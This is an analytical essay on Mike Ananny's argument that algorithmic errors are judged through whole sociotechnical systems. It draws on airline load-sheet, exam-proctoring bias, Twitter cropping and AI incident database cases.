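# Mike Ananny's "Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error": algorithmic mistakes as public problems

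## What does Ananny mean by an algorithmic error?

*Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (2022) is an essay by the communication scholar Mike Ananny about what people claim when they say that an algorithm has made a mistake. He argues that they are judging a whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. Two people can blame different parts of that arrangement for the same event, and they will then want different things repaired. The essay appeared in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, in a white paper series shared with Yale's Information Society Project, a research centre for law and technology. Its main case is exam-monitoring software at Ananny's university.

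That university is the University of Southern California (USC), where Ananny is an associate professor of communication and journalism. According to USC Annenberg's faculty page, *Mike Ananny*, his first degree was in human biology and computer science, and his doctorate was in communication. He works partly in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technologies and societies shape one another. He had written about holding algorithms to account before. A 2016 article proposed an ethics of algorithms, and a 2018 paper with Kate Crawford argued that transparency alone is a poor way to achieve accountability.

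The essay opens with the lawyers' adage that hard cases make bad law. A court can settle an unusual dispute without producing a principle worth applying to the next one. Ananny sees social scientists, journalists and activists in the same position when they take up a single grievance, which may illustrate something structural or may be a one-off. He then asks which algorithmic errors make "good" mistakes, meaning ones that point to a systematic problem that people can regulate or design around. He intends the legal comparison as a metaphor, and the essay is not about liability or tort law. The comparison is loose, because in law the court that decides a case also draws the principle from it. Algorithmic errors have no such court, so somebody else has to generalise from them, and much of the essay is about who gets to do that.

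Ananny asks what algorithmic errors are, how an apparently simple error can look quite different to people who understand the system differently, and how some ways of looking at an error turn it into a public problem, meaning one with shared consequences that people come to treat as needing collective governance. The second and third questions depend heavily on the answer to the first.

### From the algorithm to its error

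Computer scientists usually define an algorithm as a set of instructions that turns data from one state into another. Ananny accepts this definition but broadens it to include the training data, the categories that sort the data, the institutions that produce and use the algorithm, and the commercial demand for ever finer classification of consumers. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) call such a system *sociotechnical*, meaning that its social and technical parts cannot be understood separately. Ananny uses the term to argue against the common view that technology is a neutral tool and only its users have good or bad intentions.

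Ananny defines an algorithmic error as a relationship between people and machines that has "somehow failed" or has surprised those who rely on it. In other words, an algorithmic error occurs when someone judges that an algorithmic system has failed. (He uses "mistake", "failure" and "breakdown" interchangeably with "error", though he grants that they are not synonyms.) Whoever makes that judgment must already have some idea of what belongs to the system and what it ought to do, so their complaint reveals that idea.

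One of the essay's examples is the software that Twitter used to crop image previews. Twitter apologised for it in 2021, after an internal audit found that it treated white people as more salient than Black people. The software relied on records of where human eyes move. Someone who thinks of the algorithm as just the code could say that it worked as intended, by predicting where people look. Someone who counts the eye-movement records as part of the algorithm will blame the data. Others might blame the decision to automate cropping, a view that Twitter in effect accepted when it dropped the algorithm and let users choose their own previews.

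Ananny restated the definition in *Making Mistakes* (2023), describing errors as constructs of computational, psychological, organisational, infrastructural, discursive and normative forces. A definition this broad gives little help in deciding which force mattered in a given case, even though Ananny called for more precision in defining and sorting errors in the 2022 essay.

The phrase "seeing like" comes from the political scientist James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, about how governments simplify the societies they rule in order to administer them, and from later studies about seeing like a market, a survey or an infrastructure. It fits states better than errors, because a state has officials whose view of the country a scholar can reconstruct, while an error has no view, and Ananny uses the phrase for the people looking at the error. He also uses it in two ways without quite separating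 them. Sometimes it describes what everyone does when they choose how widely to draw the system and where to put the fault. Elsewhere it is advice to look broadly and with some detachment, and to ask which of the many forces behind a system failed, who says so, and what remedy follows. A software firm that blames its dataset is already seeing like an algorithmic error in the first sense, but has barely begun to do so in the second.

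### Malfunction or normal working?

Ananny compares two opposed views of error. In the first, Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University and author of *Cloud Ethics* (2020), holds that outcomes which look like errors are "integral to the algorithm's form of being". Jeffery (2021), reviewing the book, illustrates this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post hate speech on Twitter. The press treated Tay as an aberration. In Amoore's account, designers build such systems to keep changing their parameters and generate experimental outputs, so the same process produced both the hateful posts and the acceptable ones. Amoore does not think this makes the hateful posts any less worrying.

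Amoore makes a similar argument about bias in *Cloud Ethics*, a public conversation from the UNSW Centre for Ideas. A model must weight some signals more heavily than others to produce an output, and computer scientists call this bias. She concludes that no algorithm will ever be free of bias or completely fair. But this shifts between two senses of "bias", since a model's need to weight signals unequally doesn't imply that it must treat people unfairly. Her argument about Tay is better because it relies only on good and bad outputs having a common origin.

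Ananny finds the opposing view behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems going wrong, which describes its contents as "unforeseen and often dangerous failures". In this view, an error is an exception that the makers did not foresee. But whether an error was unforeseen depends on whose foresight counts. A company that publishes the false-match rate of its face-matching software has foreseen false matches in general, but not which person the police will arrest because of one.

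Ananny declines to choose between the two. He thinks it more useful to ask what is at stake in seeing an error in a particular way, and why some people see a bug where others see a system working as intended. That is a reasonable approach for someone who studies institutions, but it postpones the question of whether some of those people are wrong.

### Errors with a rate

An engineer could object to all of this by saying that many errors are technical faults, and that anyone with a set of test cases can measure their rate without first settling what an algorithm is. Machine learning depends on being able to do so. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) traces how machine learning's notion of error came about, and that history supports the objection up to a point.

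For astronomers around 1800, error was the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value. They took many measurements, worked out how errors tend to spread, and estimated the true value from the middle of the measurements. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, defined error as the difference between the response that the machine "obtained" and the response that was "desired". Unlike the astronomers' true value, the desired response is known, because someone has supplied it in advance.

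During training, the model receives an input *x*, for which the desired output is *y*, and returns its own output *f*(*x*). A loss function expresses the difference between *y* and *f*(*x*) as a single number, for instance (*y* − *f*(*x*))². The training procedure works backwards through the network, calculates how much each weight contributed to that number, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over many examples. Rosenblatt sketched the backward step. By 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made it work for networks with intermediate layers, though they could not prove that it would find the best weights.

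Once *y* and the loss function are fixed, arithmetic determines whether an output missed. Studying institutions won't change the result, and a theory of error that denied this would be a bad one. But somebody has to choose the desired output and the loss function. Campolo notes that the word "desired" brings in a norm where the astronomers had only uncertainty. The choice of loss function determines how much each mistake counts. The simplest one for sorting things into classes assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong label and 0 to every right one, so mistaking an adult for a child is as bad as the reverse. With a squared loss, a miss of ten units counts a hundred times as much as a miss of one.

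Even a reported error rate depends on choices about what to count. A celebrated image-recognition paper that Campolo quotes reports error rates of 37.5% and 17.0% for the same network on the same test photographs. The higher rate counts an error whenever the network's first guess is wrong, while the lower rate counts one only when the right answer is not among its top five guesses. Both rates are correct, and which one is tolerable depends on what the network is for. Amoore makes the same point about policing. A face-recognition system may return a score of 0.67, but people must already have debated and settled what score makes someone a person of interest.

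Chatbots show that the technical sense of error can differ widely from the ordinary one. Campolo's *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* describes everything ChatGPT writes as the product of a process of correcting errors in predicting sequences of words. A prediction is correct in this sense if it matches the word that came next in the text. A model can do very well by that measure and still tell a user something false, so a user who complains of an error and an engineer who reports a low error rate may both be right.

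Defining an error as the gap between obtained and desired output also excludes some complaints entirely. In the summer of 2020, the British authorities used an algorithm to award grades to students who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic. As Amoore describes it to the UNSW Centre for Ideas, the algorithm was an old-fashioned set of rules, with no machine learning, that limited students to the marks their school's past results made available. It largely did what its designers wanted. Amoore points out that the teenagers who marched against it wanted the government to scrap it, not make it more accurate. Anyone who thinks they were objecting to an error needs a definition closer to Ananny's than to Rosenblatt's.

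### The passengers titled "Miss"

One of the essay's other cases is awkward for Ananny because hardly anyone would dispute that it was an error. In July 2020, software at the airline TUI checked in adult women with the title "Miss" as children. The programmers had worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a woman. On a flight from Birmingham to Palma de Mallorca on 21 July with 187 passengers, the software gave 38 women a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of an adult woman's 69 kg, the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) found. The load sheet, which pilots use to calculate take-off speed and thrust, therefore understated the aircraft's weight by 1,244 kg. (Thirty-eight times the 34 kg difference is 1,292 kg; the AAIB does not explain the other 48 kg.)

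The desired output here was a number that existed before anyone complained, and pilots, passengers and programmers all wanted the same one. On 10 July, on the first flight after a system upgrade, a dispatcher and a manager at the airline noticed that the system had listed a grown woman as a child. Ananny writes that algorithmic mistakes are "not found but made", but "found" is the natural word for what happened to this one. The desired number did depend partly on convention, since 69 kg is a standard figure and not any particular woman's weight. The airline's rules also allowed a last-minute discrepancy of up to 500 kg before staff had to issue a new load sheet, but the discrepancy of 1,244 kg was clearly over that limit.

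It is less obvious where the error lay. The AAIB attributes it to a "simple flaw in the programming", but its account involves many other people. Staff had discussed passengers' titles at training meetings in February, but not the link between title and weight, and none of the acceptance tests covered titles. After the discovery on 10 July, nobody filed a safety report. Teams corrected bookings by hand, though not at weekends. From 17 July a program changed "Miss" to "Ms" automatically, but it could not correct the titles of passengers who had already checked in, and online check-in for the Palma flight opened early on a Monday, before the teams had caught up. The pilots' load sheet listed 65 children, while the flight plan listed 29. The commander thought the number high but plausible, having seen passengers cancel and change trips at short notice before the airline's pandemic shutdown.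 The morning was calm, but the crew had cautiously assumed a tailwind, which gave them just enough thrust for the true weight. The AAIB concluded that the flight had been safe.

Each of those points suggests a different remedy: a better test, a duty to report, a weekend shift, or a rule that crews must stop and query a strange passenger count. This is the part of Ananny's argument that the case supports, since an investigator can be certain that an output was wrong and still have to decide how much of the surrounding organisation to count as having failed.

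Ananny gets some details of the case wrong. He says the AAIB discovered the fault in April 2021, but that is when its report came out; airline staff had spotted the fault nine months earlier. He also writes that TUI's calculations would from then on use passengers' ages instead of assumptions about women's marital status. But the software had used the title to infer age, and the repair that the AAIB describes in detail was to change each adult "Miss" to "Ms", so the title still determined the weight. The AAIB also mentions an upgrade to the load-sheet system without saying what it changed, so the airline may have gone further. Ananny goes on to ask what other assumptions about gender sit inside business software and whether TUI could have used the episode to change how companies label data. If the repair kept the title as a stand-in for age, those questions are more relevant than he realised.

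Some readers take Ananny to mean that errors are only the product of such choices. *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, in Tech Policy Press, applies the essay to a recruitment algorithm at Amazon. It asks whether the trouble lay in the type of algorithm, the training data or the marginalisation of women in the technology sector, and concludes that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them". The airline's staff are a fairly clear counterexample. Ananny's own position is probably milder than his slogan about making and finding. The essay allows that some errors are one-offs with easy corrections. In *Oops?*, Ananny and Hudson (2025) also accept that some small, idiosyncratic failures need only a one-off fix, though they hold that "work" and "fail" depend on whose thresholds matter. On that milder reading, the definition helps little in judging whether an output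 missed an agreed target, and much more in examining who set the target and how far back anyone is prepared to look for the cause of the miss.

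## Where was the error in the exam-monitoring software?

Exam-monitoring software marks behaviour as suspicious, and people disagree about what should count as suspicious and whether a program should be marking it at all. That makes it a better test of Ananny's argument than the airline's load sheets, where everyone involved wanted the same number. Ananny also knew the case first-hand, because he sat on the USC task force that reviewed the software.

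### From webcam to flag

A university that uses *remote proctoring* has students install monitoring software on their own computers before a timed exam. The software usually records the student through the webcam and microphone and locks the computer to one browser or screen so that the student can't look things up. Some products also log keystrokes and mouse movements, or track where the student is looking.

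USC used Respondus Monitor. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) tested it at the University of Louisville and describe how it works in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*. The software relies on *face detection*, which determines whether an image contains a face, not whose face it is. It flags the recording if it finds no face, and can also flag it for a second face or a lost internet connection. It uses the flags to give each student a priority score of low, medium or high, and lists the high scorers first in the teacher's report. The teacher can then go straight to the flagged minutes without watching every exam in full.

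Vendors stress that the software doesn't decide who cheated, but what happens when it fails to detect a student's face depends on the product. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education compared three vendors after US senators had questioned them about bias. Proctorio's software could lock the student out of the exam. ExamSoft let the student take the exam and had a person check their identity afterwards. ProctorU had live proctors who could override the alert.

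### The task force's question

USC moved its teaching online in March 2020. Ananny's task force first looked at the privacy of tools such as Zoom and Respondus. After widespread news and social media reports about proctoring software, the university asked the task force to find out whether USC's system was systematically treating students of colour differently.

ExamSoft, which USC did not use, had already drawn public criticism for telling students of colour to light their faces from the front and hold their heads especially still. The task force confirmed that the software from USC's own vendor had a higher error rate for darker-skinned students, and the vendor gave much the same advice about lighting. Ananny doesn't give the error rates or explain how the task force confirmed them, though the rest of the case depends on them.

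The vendor promised an update that would make the software more accurate, but said that USC could not have the improvement independently verified. The task force did not know what thresholds the new model would use or whether the vendor would disclose the new error rate. USC would therefore have had to trust that the update worked, even though the vendor had either not found the fault or not disclosed it when USC bought the licence.

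### Testing the face detector

In the narrowest sense, Ananny writes, the error was in the part of the software that detects faces. Yoder-Himes and colleagues measured that part in the same product and the same semester, autumn 2020. They collected the software's reports on 357 students from one exam in each of four large science courses, and graded each student's skin tone from a photograph. The averages differed widely:

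| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | "Missing from frame" flags | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 92% |

The results were similar for self-reported race, with Black students averaging 2.80 flagged minutes and White students 0.85. Men and women differed little overall, except that the software detected men's faces slightly less often. However, women with darker skin were flagged about 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin. The darker group included only 24 women, so the exact multiple isn't very reliable.

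To check whether the flagged students were behaving differently, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They found no significant difference between the groups in apparent cheating, noise or leaving the frame. They suspected cheating in 12 recordings, none of them of Black students, and the software had given eight of the 12 a low priority score.

Lighting is harder to rule out. Students with darker and medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind them or to one side, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers also did not count how often each student actually left the frame, so they could not compare the flags with the events that should have caused them. They measured only how often students were flagged, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that the software falsely flagged some groups more often than others.

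The advice about lighting fits these results, but it does not always work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a New York bar candidate named Khan, whose face ExamSoft's program Examplify did not accept. He tried extra lamps, and then his bathroom, the brightest room in the apartment, and got in only after days of correspondence with customer service.

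### The room, the teacher and the contract

Ananny also locates the error in the software's requirement for a silent room with nothing moving in it. USC had provided such rooms on campus, but students taking exams at home had to find their own. He suspected that students from richer families could do this more easily, but had no data on it. The Louisville study compared noise by skin tone, race and sex but not by income, so it doesn't settle the question either.

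The evidence about disability is more concrete, though much of it is individual reports. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) collects cases of software flagging students who look away or make repetitive movements, as some neurodivergent students do. One student was removed from a test for using a zoom function allowed as an accommodation. A better face detector would not help these students, because the software detected their behaviour correctly but wrongly classified it as suspicious.

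The error may also lie with the teacher who reviews the flags. Ananny asks what teachers would think if a supposedly neutral algorithm kept reporting that Black students "cheated" more than others. Vendors answer that human judgment filters out the false alarms. ProctorU's founder compared his company's software to a smoke detector, which alerts someone in the house but doesn't call the fire department.

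Duolingo, whose English test people take at home, has since tried this out on its own reviewers. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who work there, describe the trials in *When Machines Mislead*. They planted false alerts in 170 exam sessions that had already passed the company's security checks. Each alert suggested that the test-taker had been copying text. The reviewers, trained proctors who didn't know about the experiment, were supposed to look for independent evidence in the recording. They rejected only 50% of the false alerts.

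Duolingo then told reviewers to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. In a new batch of 170 sessions, they rejected 71% of the false alerts. They also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%, though nobody knows how many of those were correct. In the first trial, they rejected 68% of the false alerts about Western test-takers and 18% of those about Chinese test-takers. In the second, they rejected 87% and 71%, and 58% of those about Indian test-takers. No nationality group had more than 30 people in either trial, and the alerts concerned typing rather than faces, so the percentages can't be applied to USC. Still, Duolingo's reviewers were trained, while USC relied on teachers who also had a course to run.

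This is good evidence for Ananny's worry about review, but it doesn't follow that people would be fairer without the software. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found that proctors were less likely to report violations by test-takers of nationalities similar to their own. Decisions that drew on AI signals seemed less prone to this than unaided decisions, although the researchers want more research before relying on that result.

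Procurement is the next place on Ananny's list. USC had not asked about unequal error rates when it first licensed the software, and the vendor had not volunteered them. This is probably the easiest of the listed places to repair, since a university can put the question in a contract and refuse to sign without an answer.

One university's contract would have a limited effect, however, because Ananny also blames an industry whose companies share the same datasets and models. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) documented an example in *Watching the watchers*, a study of the exam software that American law schools and bar examiners use. The most common program was Examplify, used by 99 of the top 180 law schools according to an early preprint of the study. The researchers reverse-engineered it and found that it checked candidates' identities with face-api.js, a ready-made model that anyone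 can download.

The task here was face matching, which compares a new picture with one already on file. The researchers ran the model on public collections of photographs, and on average it failed to match two pictures of the same person 11.47% of the time. The results by race differed between collections. In photographs from web searches, the model failed for 20% of Black people and 13% of White people. In another collection, the figures were 23% and 22%. In a set of government photographs, it failed more often for White people, at 1.1% compared with 0.57% for Black people. The disparity therefore depended on the pictures as well as the model, and a vendor who measured it on one collection could honestly report no disparity.

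Later writers have overstated this study's findings. Its photographs did not come from exams, and its tests involved no accusations. Yet *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that proctoring software wrongly flagged darker-skinned students and led to false accusations. The Louisville study, unlike this one, recorded what the software did to students.

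Last and most broadly, Ananny places the error in the university's business model. Large classes bring in tuition money at little extra cost, and they need standardized exams that a few staff can run. This explains why USC wanted the software, but not why the software missed some faces more than others. Smaller classes would have spared students from a bad detector without improving it. If class size is also part of the error, Ananny's broad definition again makes it harder to choose a repair.

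### What the university repaired

USC stopped using Respondus Monitor and offered teachers help with redesigning their exams. Ananny writes that it could instead have dropped all proctoring systems and plagiarism detectors, reduced class sizes until nobody needed automated surveillance, or replaced supervised exams with an honour code. "We did none of these things", he writes. He attributes this to a narrow rationale that the software was too unreliable to use.

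The documents only partly support Ananny's account. The Provost, Charles Zukoski, announced the decision in a letter to USC faculty, which Ananny dates to 26 January 2021. Zukoski wrote that the university had heard "a number of concerns about fairness and privacy", a phrase Ananny quotes, but he did not mention reliability. Some of the difference is in vocabulary, because Ananny counts a failure to treat students equitably as a kind of unreliability. Ananny is also describing the task force's recommendation, and the Provost may have put the same reasons in different words.

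A later passage of the letter supports Ananny better. Zukoski explained that Respondus was modifying its software to address the concerns, and that USC might then reconsider. Teachers could keep using the same company's LockDown Browser. USC thus treated the problem as a fault in a product, which left the practice of monitoring students at home largely unchanged.

Six days earlier, though, Zukoski had gone further. According to the minutes of the USC Academic Senate's *Meeting of January 20, 2021*, he described proctored exams as a traditional style of assessment that works poorly online and "may be outdated for in-person teaching as well". He also announced a joint task force with the Senate to review how the university assesses learning, online and on campus. This is close to the larger question that Ananny says went unasked. He may be right that little came of it, since he reports that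 USC still relied on large classes and plagiarism detectors when he wrote. But he presents the decision as a sign of how big a repair the university could imagine, when its Provost had evidently already considered more extensive changes.

An invented example shows what USC would have gained by waiting for the update. Suppose that 1,000 honest students in each of two groups take an exam, and that the software flags 30 in one group and 90 in the other. The update brings both groups to 30, which removes the disparity and leaves 60 fewer honest students under suspicion. That is a real improvement, but the software still flags 60 honest students. Their teachers could also bring the disparity back. If they rejected false flags as unevenly as Duolingo's reviewers did in the first trial, they would clear about 20 students in one group and 5 in the other. And nobody has yet had to ask whether the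 university should monitor these exams at all. That question can't be answered from the error rates without some idea of how much cheating the software prevents and what else the university could do about it.

People who take remotely proctored exams have become more willing to accept them. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people who had experienced remote proctoring, and 77% thought it struck a sensible balance between privacy and exam integrity, compared with 41% in a similar survey from 2020. The earlier participants were students and most of the later ones were not, but the researchers found no difference between students and others in their own sample. They suggest that convenience and resignation both contributed to the change.

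### Unequal errors without evidence of harm

Ananny writes that USC's algorithm was "systematically treating our students of color differently", but three pages later he writes that the task force "found no evidence of harm or discrimination". He doesn't explain how both can be true, but a failure to detect a face damages a student's record only if the software flags the recording, a teacher watches it and believes the flag, and the university then brings a case. The task force had evidence that the software treated students unequally, but had found no student who had suffered as a result. The minutes are consistent with that reading, since Zukoski told the Senate that nobody had raised any incidents at USC and that the concerns came from elsewhere and from the group he had convened.

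An absence of complaints is weak evidence, however. Official records at Louisville showed that the software was never the main evidence in a reported cheating case and was supporting evidence in only three. But teachers there told the researchers informally that they often relied on its flags and rarely reported the results to anyone. Records of cheating cases would also leave out a student who sat through the exam with a lamp in her face and passed.

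One such student, Robin Pocornie, did complain. She was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, which used Proctorio for its exams in 2020–21. The software repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times it shut her out mid-exam. She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines, as Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) points out.

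Pocornie could not inspect the software, so the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did not require her to prove that it had discriminated. In an interim ruling of December 2022, summarised in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated*, the Institute accepted a presumption of discrimination on two grounds. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had given her trouble. VU then had ten weeks to rebut the presumption. It had cited an outside study that the vendor had commissioned, but the study was not public, and the Institute gave it little weight. Accepting the study would have meant trusting the vendor, and USC's vendor had asked for much the same kind of trust.

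VU won in October 2023, when the Institute ruled that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that hers came from causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's warning that the judgment "does not rule out" discrimination by such software in other situations. The Institute was deciding what caused one student's difficulties, so she could lose even if the software generally did worse on darker skin. At USC, by contrast, there was a known difference between groups but no known victim.

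The Institute was also more lenient than Ananny about procurement. It did not blame VU for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. It did blame VU for taking seven months to deal with the complaint. According to *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* in Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. VU's apology, in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), refers only to a lack of sufficient care. Proctorio then placed the fault with its customer by cancelling its contract with VU over the handling of the complaint, as it announced in *Our commitment to our principles*.

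## Who decides what counts as an error, and what follows?

USC's vendor told the task force that more data and better models would make its software treat students equally, whatever their skin colour. The vendor blamed the data, which it could improve without anyone reconsidering the exams. Ananny examines three such framings. Each places the cause of an error in one part of the system, points to one kind of remedy and leaves out some questions.

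### Data, misuse and progress

In the first framing, errors come from biased data, and the remedy is a larger or more varied dataset. Ananny objects that this leaves little room to ask whether being in the dataset could itself harm people, or whether the system should exist. He imagines a sentencing algorithm trained on the records of everyone ever imprisoned. Its dataset would be complete, but the algorithm could still reinforce racist patterns of imprisonment. A bigger sample corrects for leaving people out but not for discrimination in the records. Still, the framing is sometimes correct. If a face detector was trained on too few dark-skinned faces, adding more may well improve it.

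In the second framing, a third party is at fault for misusing the technology. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software, which falsely matched 28 members of Congress with arrest mugshots. According to Ananny, Amazon replied that the ACLU had misunderstood the toolkit and ignored the recommended threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. This reply implies that customers should fix the problem by following the instructions. Amazon had a point, since a higher threshold produces fewer false matches (though more missed ones). But Amazon didn't address who should set the default threshold, or whether anyone should deploy software whose errors affect some groups more than others.

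It is often hard to say who is responsible for misuse. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that large companies release general-purpose models, which other people then apply to specific tasks. If the company hasn't said clearly what its model is for, it may share the blame. The paper treats tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, which is more optimistic than Ananny's essay.

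In the third framing, errors are a necessary step towards a better system. Ananny's example is Tesla, but he wrongly describes "Insane" and "Ludicrous", which are acceleration settings for a human driver, as versions of the company's self-driving software that allowed more aggressive acceleration and lane changing. According to *Acceleration Modes*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, they increase peak torque by about 30% and 60%. Fehrenbacher (2015), in *Tesla reveals new Model S options including "Ludicrous mode"*, reported "Ludicrous" as an option for faster acceleration. The headline of the Washington Post article he cites says that Tesla had tempted drivers with "Insane" mode and was now tracking them to judge their safety. Ananny seems to have merged the acceleration mode with the self-driving software.

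Tesla's "Mad Max" self-driving setting is closer to what he describes. It makes the car speed and weave through traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Tesla beta-tested the setting in 2018, removed it after a public outcry, and brought it back in 2025.

The idea that errors are how the software improves doesn't depend on the mistaken example. Consumer Reports objected that Tesla was testing unfinished self-driving features on public roads, where other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians did not know they were part of an experiment. Under this framing, the company has nothing to fix. The framing also leaves out whom a company may experiment on and what their consent would require.

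Ananny calls this part of his essay "Toward a Typology", and its three framings are only a start on one. They can overlap, since Rekognition's critics could blame its data while Amazon blamed the critics. They also don't cover every error. The airline's "Miss" fits none of them, because the programmers had made a wrong assumption about a word. Ananny gives no rule for choosing between framings, or for deciding when to stop widening the search for causes. He comes closest when he recommends honesty about "how far and how fast remedies can go". That might mean stopping at causes that somebody can change, but he also complains that institutions treat too little as changeable.

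### How Twitter came to withdraw its software

Twitter audited its own image-cropping software and then gave it up, but users had already exposed the problem in public, which may have pushed the company to see its error broadly. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes how a Twitter user posted what he called "a horrible experiment" in September 2020. He made two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, so that the software had to crop one of them out. Both times it kept McConnell. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including characters from *The Simpsons*, and journalists put screenshots in their articles. Twitter eventually said that the algorithm was harmful and that it had been wrong to use any algorithm to decide whose faces people see.

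Shaffer Shane argues that people construct AI incidents, much as Ananny says they construct errors. He suggests that the cropping test spread because anyone could repeat it and because a screenshot of the result made sense wherever it appeared. The test also made the algorithm alone seem to blame, a simplification that Shaffer Shane thinks helped make the case for removing the algorithm.

Twitter's response is a difficulty for Ananny, who expects a narrow view of an error to produce a narrow repair. A crude accusation against one piece of software led Twitter to abandon automated cropping altogether, while a USC task force that discussed economics and teaching methods recommended dropping one product. One case proves little, and Twitter could give up cropping with almost no loss. But how far a repair goes may depend as much on what an organization would lose by making it as on how people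 see the error.

Ananny asks why it took an outcry to force the audit, and why independent researchers had no access to the system beforehand. Shaffer Shane's account also suggests that some errors are likely to stay hidden unless an insider reports them. Users can test a cropping algorithm in public, but a passenger can't see the weight on a load sheet, and a student can't see how the software ranked her exam.

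### The power to declare a failure

In *Making Mistakes*, Ananny argues that the power to declare failures and trigger fixes is a form of control over sociotechnical systems that researchers have largely neglected. People who declare a failure also say how the system should work, and those who start the repair decide which parts change and which stay the same. Someone with enough authority can also prevent a repair by declaring that nothing has failed.

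These powers don't always belong to the same people. Twitter's users declared a failure, but only Twitter could change the software. At the airline, staff noticed the fault and corrected bookings by hand, but the permanent repair had to wait for programmers. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* applies the idea to news organisations that use generative AI. It treats the power to define, prioritise and fix one's own errors as a key part of press freedom. So this power can look like evasion in a software company and independence in a newspaper, and whether it is good depends on who else can check its use.

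One way to use this power is to call an error inevitable. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that software makers could escape blame by treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with Cooper and other colleagues, argues that machine learning has made the excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Developers distrust a model that scores 100%, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

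They give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%, which means about 600 mistakes on 10,000 images. If the system performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected those mistakes. If it does worse, they can blame a bug for the difference. Either way, a patient with a missed cancer may find nobody who will answer for it. But even if 600 mistakes are inevitable at 94% accuracy, somebody chose to use a system with that accuracy and decided whether a doctor would check the results. What counts as inevitable also changes over time, because better debugging tools can make it negligent to miss a bug that was once unavoidable.

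Some people tolerate errors to learn from them, not to avoid blame. Lin and Jackson (2023), in *From Bias to Repair*, did fieldwork with data scientists in a government institution and a non-profit organisation. They found that errors revealed collaborations nobody had noticed while the system worked, drew in new people, and changed whose expertise counted. Data scientists used errors to learn from the people who label their data and from specialists in the subject. Lin and Jackson therefore recommend an "artful living with error" over trying to eliminate it. Their study is a useful corrective to Ananny's examples, in which institutions mostly defend themselves. But labellers and specialists already have some part in the project, whereas a student taking an exam at home has none and can't negotiate over a flag she never sees.

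### What the databases count

People outside a company can declare a failure by reporting it to a public database. The AI Incident Database, which referred to "unforeseen" failures when Ananny wrote, now defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Nobody has to show that the event was unforeseen. The database records public allegations without judging whether each one is true.

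According to the AI Incident Database, computer scientists and philosophers have not settled what artificial intelligence is, so its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Each awkward case can produce a rule for later ones. This process is perhaps the closest thing algorithmic errors have to the courts in Ananny's opening comparison, although the editors cannot order a remedy.

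In 2022, Ananny put the database's size at over 1,700 failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted just over 750 incidents, so Ananny had probably counted news reports, several of which can describe the same incident. The website Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, which would bring the total to more than 1,100 by the end of 2025. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, so its growth reflects journalists' interest as well as the number of failures.

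Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used this database and a similar one to classify 499 incidents by what had failed. An incident could fall into more than one category.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
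| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

Most of the malicious uses involved deepfakes, such as fake pornography or impersonations of company executives. These incidents are hard to call algorithmic errors, because the software usually did what its user wanted. Most of the victims had never used the system, and they have good reason to say that something failed, though what failed may have been the law or the decision to release the software.

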